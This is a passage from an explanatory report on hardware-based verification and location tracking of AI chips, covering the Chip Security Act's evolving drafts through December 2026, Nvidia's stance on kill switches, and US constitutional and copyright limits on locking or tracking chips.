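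| Physical sensors | Devices measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Predicting what honest work should look like; detecting declarations designed to pass a partial repeat; making tamper-proof server enclosures |

Inspectors could add taps and sensors to chips already in use. Both sides could agree on one simple design, publish it and take apart random samples. A sensor also doesn't have to compete with other chips on speed, so its makers can put security first.

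Outside devices, however, have to infer what the chip is doing. A tap that captures all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware that often shares a package with the AI chip. A tap further away captures less. It also needs unencrypted traffic or a copy of the key, which conflicts with proposals to encrypt the links between chips. Power readings leave a margin of error, so Baker and colleagues think off-chip checks suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. That tolerance shrinks as building a dangerous model takes less computing.

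Achieving the smallest margins of error might require a separate sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. The data would go to a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, and the country under inspection would control what information leaves the building.

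MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an off-chip system that engineers could, in principle, assemble from existing parts. Guards and inspectors would make sure the devices are wired correctly but would not need to examine the silicon in depth. Seals and physical identities could add protection but would not be the only defence. The system relies on guarding a building, which is a more familiar problem than trusting a chip, but it helps only at sites that inspectors know about.

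### How long deployment would take

If leading firms began serious work on secure on-chip controls in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and January 2031, based on CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years. Adding Ansari's four years for deployment, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035. If the first version had a flaw in its silicon, part of the four-year deployment would have to be repeated.

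O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years or that companies upgrade every two. Fast replacement would remove unprotected chips from use and, if each generation fixes the flaws of the last, force attackers to start again. But a company that cannot legally buy new chips has a strong reason to keep its old ones running.

Growth in the world's AI computing power would reduce the old chips' share of it even if nobody retired any. If the total doubled every year, chips in use at the start would provide a sixteenth of it after four years. That might be good enough for export controls, because their aim is to limit a rival's access to the best hardware.

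Old chips are a bigger problem for a rule on dangerous training runs, because they could still be enough for a forbidden run even if their share of the world's computing power became tiny. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100s can reach the EU's threshold in about a month, and they provide less than one two-thousandth of the computing power that Epoch AI's estimates imply the world had at the end of 2025.

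Governments could pay to replace the old chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia has sold many more chips since 2023. Firmware updates and off-chip devices would be much cheaper, so O'Gara and colleagues consider anything that works on existing chips especially valuable.

Chips made outside the scheme may be a bigger problem than old ones. Assessments of China's chip industry differ widely. Ansari cites Shrivastava, who describes Chinese chipmaking as "generations behind" in areas such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Ansari also cites Cheung, who reports that Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a company can design a good chip and still struggle to manufacture it in large numbers.

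Ansari gives no figures for Chinese output, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough upper limit. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million in total. Chinese-made chips must have provided less than the remaining 1.3 million or so, because that figure also includes chips that Chinese companies bought legally. This limit is at least as uncertain as the smuggling estimate, and it doesn't account for growth in production in 2026.

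Controls on American chips could also speed up that growth. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls encourage the rival country to develop its own technology, while buyers can evade lenient ones. A lock that foreign customers distrust might have an effect similar to that of strict controls, even if it worked perfectly.

An agreement with China could also cover Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing features, but American inspectors would find Huawei's features as hard to trust as China would find Nvidia's. A power meter, by contrast, works on either company's chips.

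A government that wants to limit how much AI computing a rival has gains little from even a perfect lock on Nvidia's chips if the rival can buy enough chips from other companies. Nintendo never faced this problem in the same form. It lost a sale when a customer bought a Sega console, but its lock still controlled which games ran on its own machines, which was all Nintendo needed the lock to do.

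## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandates, 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia chose to make its location software a condition of business for some foreign customers, and it could drop that condition. The Chip Security Act would remove that choice by directing the Commerce Department to require some means of detecting diversion for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

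### How the text changed

In its original form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require a location verification mechanism on advanced chips. Nobody could export a chip, or transfer it within a foreign country, without one. The bill did not specify how the mechanism should work. It covered chips and computers under certain export control classification numbers, whether or not they were meant for data centres. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

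The original bill would also have given Commerce a year to study mechanisms beyond location verification, including "workload verification methods" and ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work. Commerce would then have had to require any it judged appropriate within another two years. An off-switch could therefore have become compulsory within three years without another vote in Congress.

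Later drafts closed that route. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the first deadline to a year and added a clause saying that nothing in the Act would direct Commerce to require location hardware, a kill switch or geofencing (a function that stops or limits a chip outside a permitted area). An August version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept these changes and no longer mentioned workload checks or modifying stolen chips. It was plainly unfinished, with a drafter's question, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", still in brackets next to the power to keep a record of exported chips.

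Both drafts list four acceptable methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certificates from a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips
- timed pings to a landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence

The bill began as a mandate for location features on chips. Audits and certificates do not depend on any feature of the chip, so an exporter might now be able to comply by having someone count servers.

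The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when a Super Micro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee approved the bill, by 42–0 according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, but by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government.

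The committee's version kept the one-year deadline and the choice of methods. Its main requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is a mechanism that reliably verifies whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". This is easier than locating the chip, because a verifier only has to rule out China and a few other countries. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), firms involved in making, selling or transferring advanced AI chips would also have to give Commerce information on request, even if they needed no export licence. The drafts before and after this version all have the clause on kill switches and geofencing.

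For the next defence bill, Huizenga then wrote a longer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The table compares it with the 2025 texts.

| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
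| Chips covered | Advanced chips and computers under listed export control numbers | The same, if marketed for AI data centres | Data-centre products only, without central processing units or network switch chips |
| Permitted methods | Any that verifies location | Audits, certificates, pings or others | The same, or a combination |
| Reporting | Compulsory, on credible information of diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
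| Kill switches and geofencing | No exclusion | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them | The same |

The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require reporting, but it broadens the circumstances that would trigger a report. A company might have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This would include a chip that stopped responding to pings. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips failed each day, the company could have to file up to 1,000 reports daily. The number would depend heavily on how long Commerce gave owners to resolve a failure.

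The clause on kill switches is weaker than a ban. It means only that the Act can't be read as an instruction to require them, and another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. Foreign customers worried about a remote off-switch therefore get some reassurance about this Act, but none about what the US government might do later.

### What Commerce would have to decide

The June text would require Commerce to report its recommendations to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027.

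The requirement would apply only "to the extent consistent with" the department's own recommendations, which must be technically feasible, cost-effective and good for US technology leadership. Commerce could also set different methods for different regions and companies. It might use this power sensibly, for example by accepting certificates from a large American cloud company while requiring pings from a new data centre in Malaysia, or it might accept just an annual inventory from everyone.

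The choice between a yearly inventory and pings would matter a great deal in a case like that of the smuggler who showed inspectors 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre and then shipped them to China. If the inventory took place on the same date every year, the smuggler could have almost a year before anyone noticed. If the chips were pinged instead, they would stop responding or start responding late within days of leaving, though someone would have to read the results and act on them.

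Finding missing chips also requires a record of which chips should be where. The June amendment would let Commerce record each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from designers, sellers and distributors, but would not require it to keep such a record. The main requirement would also apply only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would miss chips already overseas that stay with their owner.

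Commerce could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. To do so, it would have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security interests, and that its other export powers had not dealt adequately with foreign chips outside the Act. The test is demanding as written, but Commerce itself would decide whether it had been met. Commerce has also approved large sales of AI chips to Chinese buyers, so it may not favor strict controls.

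### Into the defence bill

Members of Congress often attach other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, because it has passed every year for half a century. By November 2026 the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House had passed its own version without comparable chip restrictions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), so that version apparently did not include Huizenga's June amendment.

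Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute renewed pressure for the bills to a controversy over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspected the former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, a claim Beijing rejects. House leaders of both parties then supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

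On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the inclusion of all three bills. Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, wrote that he was the last lawmaker who needed to agree and that the bills had changed very little. She wrote that the Chip Security Act would make Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which fits the choice of methods in the June amendment.

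Negotiators had not published the final text when she wrote, so inclusion was not yet certain, and Congress still had to pass the package. Lawmakers had circulated revised wording in November, so the deadlines and the reporting duty may differ from those in the June amendment. A year earlier, with White House support, Nvidia had led a successful effort to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. As of 11 November, the administration had discussed the three new measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

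### China's summons and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers within US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. The US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

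By then Congress had published only the May version of the bill, which included a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Beijing's concern about remote shutdown therefore had some basis. But the clause on kill switches was already in the draft of 15 July, so the drafters did not add it in response to the summons.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a blog post on 5 August that the company's chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in control that someone else can operate is a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to use.

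Reber's argument is strong against a remote off-switch, because anyone who stole the means of operating it might be able to stop data centres around the world. It is much weaker against a timed location check. His distinction also rests on consent. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location software, fitted that distinction well while it was optional. A neocloud that must install the software consents less freely, although the software still cannot switch off its chips.

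The summons also damaged the commercial case for these features. CNAS had suggested that the US government could reward chipmakers for adding them with better access to export markets. But in China, even suspicion that a chip had such features put its sales at risk. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. It is hard to judge how much the alleged back doors mattered, because Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

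Nvidia now has less to lose in China. According to Eastland, it tells investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. The larger commercial risk is that customers in other countries come to share Beijing's suspicion.

The June amendment could also revive the argument with Beijing, because it does not exempt chips sold legally to China. A licensed Chinese buyer would presumably have to accept audits, pings or some other check. Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put them into the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

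### "Potentially infeasible"

The bill's sponsors claimed in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

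Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the bill's tracking measures. Their reaction in technical discussions, he said, was "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this or respond to requests for comment. Foster had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt tracking voluntarily, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

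The only source for the conversation is a co-sponsor of the bill, who has an interest in showing that it would work. His account is still plausible because engineers had already demonstrated timed checks on H100 chips, and Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement 18 days after the interview.

The association's objection still has some basis. Nobody has published error rates for location checks on AI chips, so "untested" fairly describes pings as an enforcement tool. The association also represents chipmakers other than Nvidia, some of which might have to build a similar system from scratch.

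"Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of the whole bill. Companies already know how to count servers, and Commerce could require only techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law. This flexibility answers the industry's complaint by allowing Commerce to require less. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options.

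Security specialists also warned that a mandatory mechanism could itself be a way into the chip. The August 2025 draft addressed part of this risk by not directing Commerce to require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 amendment changed the wording to "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for a small added risk. Commerce would have to consult security experts before writing its first rules, but it would not be explicitly required to analyse new vulnerabilities until an assessment due two years after enactment, when the first mechanisms should already be in use.

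### Smuggling, costs and lost customers

The case for the bill starts with smuggling. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, urged members to support the bill as a bipartisan national security measure. Huizenga presented it as a way to spread good security practices and carry out the Trump administration's AI plan.

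Nvidia disputes the size of the problem. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. On 1 December Huang testified in private to a House committee, and Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had accepted that some chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This is compatible with Nvidia's October statement, because "some" could be very few. Epoch AI's much higher smuggling estimate conflicts with that statement.

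Sponsors have also argued that better security would help exporters. In the original bill's preamble, they anticipated "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries once chips had these mechanisms. The August 2025 draft mentioned faster licensing for chips with improved mechanisms. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce would only have to tell Congress about any changes to export controls that it recommends, so chipmakers would have to meet the requirement without a guarantee of easier exports.

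Official cost estimates do not establish how much companies would pay. The Congressional Budget Office expects that BIS would need ten more staff under the committee's version, at $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million through 2031. The new staff would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no separate money for a network of landmark servers or for extra inspectors.

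The Budget Office also concluded that the private sector's costs would stay below $214 million a year, the level at which a federal mandate counts as large. But that conclusion covers only the cost of supplying information, for companies that do not need an export licence. It leaves out the cost of building and running the mechanisms, because the relevant budget law does not count conditions attached to an export licence as mandates.

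Opponents worry more about lost sales than about compliance costs. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the three chip bills with a law he voted for in 1998. That law put commercial communications satellites under the export rules for weapons, after reports that US satellite companies might have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of those rules. He fears that buyers will likewise choose AI chips without American restrictions. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

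The satellite case shows that buyers will pay to avoid American rules, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence against the Chip Security Act. They cover sales inside China, where US sales restrictions and Beijing's own preferences already limit Nvidia, and no location mandate was in force. The Business Times calls the loss of a protected home market to Huawei the strongest surviving argument against the export hawks. That argument applies mainly to sales bans, because a location requirement lets customers in Brazil or Malaysia keep buying American chips if they accept an audit or a ping.

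A better test would be whether such customers switch suppliers after Nvidia makes Fleet Intelligence compulsory. A Brazilian cloud company might find the software a nuisance but still prefer Nvidia's chips. It might react differently if it thought the next law would let US officials turn the chips off.

### Supporters who want more

Rehman supports the bill's aim but finds the committee's version too weak. She first objects that it requires only "periodic" audits. If inspectors announce their visits well in advance, an owner can put the hardware in order before they arrive. She wants random or very short-notice inspections, as in nuclear verification. The June amendment still says "periodic". However, Commerce could make the visits random when it writes the rules, or order the random return of chips to an embassy as one of its "other mechanisms".

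She also objects to the long deadlines, which she suspects result from industry pressure. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce might not require stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030, by which time chipmakers could have replaced their products twice. The original bill would have allowed three years and obliged Commerce to require any extra mechanism it judged appropriate, whereas under the June amendment Commerce "may" do so.

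Rehman has no legal background and says she did not research her post deeply, but the June text supports both of her complaints. The deadlines are upper limits, as she notes, so a determined Commerce Department could move faster.

### Rented chips

No version of the Act would stop a barred company from renting a chip that stays in a permitted location. Commerce addressed that gap in its interim rule of November 2026.

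Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, bought AI chips for local customers and now wants to rent most of them to an AI developer headquartered in Shanghai. The chips would still pass every location check because they would not move. Under the November rule, the operator may still need a licence before it begins supplying significant computing power to the developer.

The rule controls rented computing indirectly, through the export conditions attached to the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require a licence for remote access itself when the use could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy. Under either measure, a Shanghai developer could try to conceal its identity by renting through a company registered in Singapore, so Commerce would depend on the operator's customer records and on its own investigators.

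According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November. The listing restricts their future access to American technology but does not disable the chips they already have.

An agency rule is also easier to undo than a statute. Commerce gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. The AI Overwatch Act would write some limits on remote access into law, so a later administration could not withdraw them by changing its export policy.

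### Foster's licensing bill

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that is much stricter than the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. Under the Chip Security Act, if a ping shows that a chip has moved to Shenzhen, officials can investigate the seller and refuse to license its next order, but the chip keeps working, whereas a licensing system could disable it.

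Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should help Foster get a hearing. He would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. He would also have to win over the companies and foreign governments that accepted the Chip Security Act partly because it did not call for a kill switch.

The design of the licence check will matter as much as the votes in Congress. If a chip checks its licence only when it connects to a network, a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping the data centre offline. Petrie's expiring allowances would prevent this.

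## Legal limits on locking and tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would apply to chips sent abroad. A licensing law like the one Foster plans could also cover chips in American data centres, where officials have much weaker statutory powers and owners have constitutional rights. No court appears to have ruled on a compulsory lock or tracker in an AI chip, so lawyers have to reason from cases about phones, hotels, a yacht and printer cartridges.

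### Why exports are easier to regulate

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce authority over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which a chip gets a new user or use within the same foreign country. BIS can attach conditions to a licence for any of these, and could require the chip to report its location. The original Chip Security Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, used the same definitions and applied its requirements to the same three events, so it would not cover a chip that never left the United States.

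Companies have little chance of overturning export decisions in court. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law businesses usually use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend a Chinese textile maker's Entity List designation, because the court could intervene only if the Commerce Department had clearly exceeded its powers.

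Officials have no comparable statute for chips used domestically. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock et al., 2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing advanced models and critical hardware would "almost certainly" need new legislation. It finds the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act particularly promising among existing powers.

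President Biden's 2023 order on reporting AI training and safety tests relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The Washington Times (2024) reported that some members of a House committee objected that this went too far. President Trump revoked the order before any court settled whether this use of the act was lawful. Even if it was, a power to collect information would not clearly let officials make a company build a lock into its chips. According to a 2026 Lawfare article, it is unclear whether a president could order the vetting of AI models, and the emergency powers act is not a basis for doing so.

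Congress could presumably fill the gap, since it can regulate interstate commerce, but companies in the United States have stronger constitutional objections than companies abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from an American search, and in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has little constitutional defence against an American tracking rule, while a company in Ohio can raise every objection discussed below.

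### Location, usage and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to find out which phones were near the scene. The Court let a lower court decide whether that warrant made the search reasonable.

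The ruling probably does not protect the location of an AI chip. The Court relied on the fact that a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and Google recorded the phone's position every two minutes or so, often to within 20 metres. An AI chip stays in a rack, and a timed check may place it only within several hundred kilometres. But if a court did protect a chip's location, officials could not avoid the rule by checking rarely, because the justices rejected the argument that two hours of data were too little to count.

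Usage reports raise a different problem, because they can reveal what a company is developing. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that the Fourth Amendment probably does not cover figures such as how much computing power a customer bought. Under older Supreme Court rulings, people generally lose protection for bank records and dialled phone numbers when they share them with a company. Lu thinks encrypted training data would keep its protection, because encrypting data, like locking a briefcase, is an attempt to keep others out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to translating a text into another language, which has never created a right to privacy. The Supreme Court has not settled whether encryption preserves Fourth Amendment protection.

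*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) proposes limiting on-chip reports to critical information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a training run exceeded a threshold, and excluding the training data. Weight snapshots would disclose much more than a threshold report, since anyone who obtained a full copy of the weights could run the model.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels keep guest records for 90 days and show them to police on demand. The Court objected that a hotel owner who refused could be arrested without first being able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) lists the four closely regulated industries the Court exempted: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. Little writes in *Opinion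 analysis* that the Court appeared to narrow this exemption, so neither data centres nor regulators can assume it would cover data centres.

When a chip reports automatically, its owner has no obvious point at which to object. A domestic law could let owners challenge the reporting requirement before reporting starts, or it could keep detailed logs on site until officials make a specific request that the owner can contest.

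Whether the Fourth Amendment applies also depends on who does the search. It restricts the government, so a company can search for its own reasons. Lu compares cloud monitoring with cases about images of child abuse, in which several appeals courts held that internet companies were not government agents. In one case, the law required Google to report images it found but not to search for them. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence looks like a private business choice. If Congress ordered Nvidia to do the checks, a court would be more likely to treat the company as a government agent.

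### Disabling property and the Fifth Amendment

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use, and cannot deprive anyone of property without due process. Courts have not decided whether remotely switching off a chip would break either rule.

*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), which is about trade secrets rather than hardware, explains how courts identify a taking. A rule that removes all economically beneficial use of property may automatically be a taking, though judges disagree about whether this applies to anything other than land. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule interfered with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and whether it resembles an outright seizure.

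If officials permanently disabled 10,000 H100s worth $300 million, and their American owner had broken no law, the owner would have a strong takings claim because the chips would be scrap. The claim would be much weaker if a late licence had shut the chips down for three days. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

The owner's expectations would depend on whether the lock was added before or after the sale. Someone who buys an AI chip with a disclosed, expiring licence has accepted a restriction, as buyers of Nvidia's mining-limited cards did. A firmware update that adds the same lock to chips already sold is more vulnerable to a legal claim.

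A smuggler would have little basis for objecting to a lock on illegally exported chips, because the government can already seize such goods. Deciding who is a smuggler is harder. In 1974 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without first notifying its owner, partly because someone could have sailed it away. Officials could make the same argument for locking AI chips without notice, since chips are even easier to hide. But they would still need to offer a prompt hearing afterwards and a way to restore any chips locked by mistake.

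Usage reports can also give rise to a takings claim if they expose trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as private property. Musser reports that Elon Musk's company xAI relied on that ruling when it sued over a California law requiring disclosures about training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any trade secret. The case is on appeal.

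A chip law could reduce this risk by sending compensation claims to arbitration first, as in the scheme the Court accepted in 1984. The government may also owe nothing for property it takes in an emergency. This would support the suggestion in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that remote enforcement may be justified only when the expected harm is extremely high. Routine export enforcement would rarely qualify as an emergency.

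### What a chip may compute

No court appears to have decided whether training an AI model counts as speech under the First Amendment, but appeals courts have decided that source code can. One ruled this way in 2000, when a law professor challenged export controls on encryption programs he wanted to publish online. Another agreed in 2001 but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed.

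By the same reasoning, a court would probably accept a limit on the number of operations in a training run more readily than a rule about which political opinions a model may express. An operating licence would be legally riskier if officials could withhold it because they disliked what the customer planned to train. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to either approve a film or go to court promptly, and developers could ask for similar protection.

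Reporting rules can also compel speech. The government can generally make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks this rule covers routine usage figures, but that a cloud company could object to having to judge whether a customer's model might help with malicious activity. Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption tools would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, but the case ended without a ruling on it.

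### Who can compel the signing key

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI wanted to guess the phone's passcode, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The judge ordered Apple to write a version of its software without this protection or the delays between guesses.

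The FBI needed Apple to sign the software, which Apple could have restricted to that one phone. Apple replied that once it built the tool, officials would demand it for other phones. Government lawyers then suggested in a footnote that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead.

Both sides argued about the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 to make a telephone company help the police record dialled numbers. Apple argued that writing new software was a much greater burden. The FBI withdrew after an outside party unlocked the phone, so the legal question remains open, as Bernabei and colleagues note. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request that February, but neither judge's decision binds other courts.

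A chipmaker that ran a licensing system would be in a weaker position to resist a court order than Apple was. Its server could already refuse to renew a licence, so it could not easily claim that stopping one customer's chips would be burdensome. This partly supports Nvidia's refusal to build a kill switch, because a court cannot order a company to use a kill switch it does not have. Petrie's proposal to share the signing power would also limit what any one court could compel, if the key holders were in different countries.

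### Breaking a lock and reselling a chip

Someone who bypasses a lock on an AI chip might violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and selling tools to do so. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can cover locks on devices. Sony sued George Hotz under this law in 2011 after he published a key for the PlayStation 3. He settled and agreed not to do it again, but the key had already spread online.

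Every three years the Librarian of Congress can allow exemptions from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing digital locks. One exemption let people unlock their phones for use on another network, until the Librarian let it lapse for phones bought after January 2013. Congress restored it in 2014 after a public campaign. A separate exemption lets owners bypass a phone's software restrictions to run apps the maker has not approved. No exemption lets the owner of an AI chip defeat an export control, though the one for good-faith security research could help independent experts test a chip's lock.

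The ban may not cover an AI chip's licence check. In 2004 an appeals court refused to let Lexmark, a printer company, use the Act to stop a rival from imitating the chips in its toner cartridges. The court reasoned that anyone who had bought a printer could already read the software the lock supposedly protected. A chipmaker would have a better case if its licence check kept users from reading encrypted firmware, but courts disagree about how closely a lock must relate to copyright. An export licence that forbids tampering would be a firmer basis for prosecution because it wouldn't depend on copyright.

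Lexmark also lost a Supreme Court case in 2017 over whether it could use patents to control cartridges after selling them. It had sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, bypassed the chips that prevented reuse, and resold the cartridges. The Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, wherever the sale takes place and whatever restrictions the company announces. Lexmark could still sue a customer who had broken a contract, but it could not use patents against later owners.

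Under this ruling, Nvidia could not sue a buyer in Shenzhen for patent infringement merely for using a chip that Nvidia first sold to a server maker in Taiwan. The ruling does not stop Nvidia from building locks, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies could use hardware to enforce their own terms of service. The ruling also does not limit export law, which can still apply after a chip passes through a chain of resellers, when Nvidia's contracts no longer can.

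### Europe's order to open the iPhone

The European Union has limited Apple's power to lock its own devices. The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that control important routes between businesses and customers. In September 2023, the European Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper for the App Store and the iPhone's operating system. From March 2024, Apple had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, though only to a certain extent, according to Ekonomist's *AB Mahkemesi Apple'ın davasını reddetti*.

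Apple argued that apps from outside its own store would expose users to malware and fraud. The Act addresses this concern by allowing a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect a device. Apple still checks and signs apps from other stores, so the law weakened Apple's commercial control without removing the technical lock.

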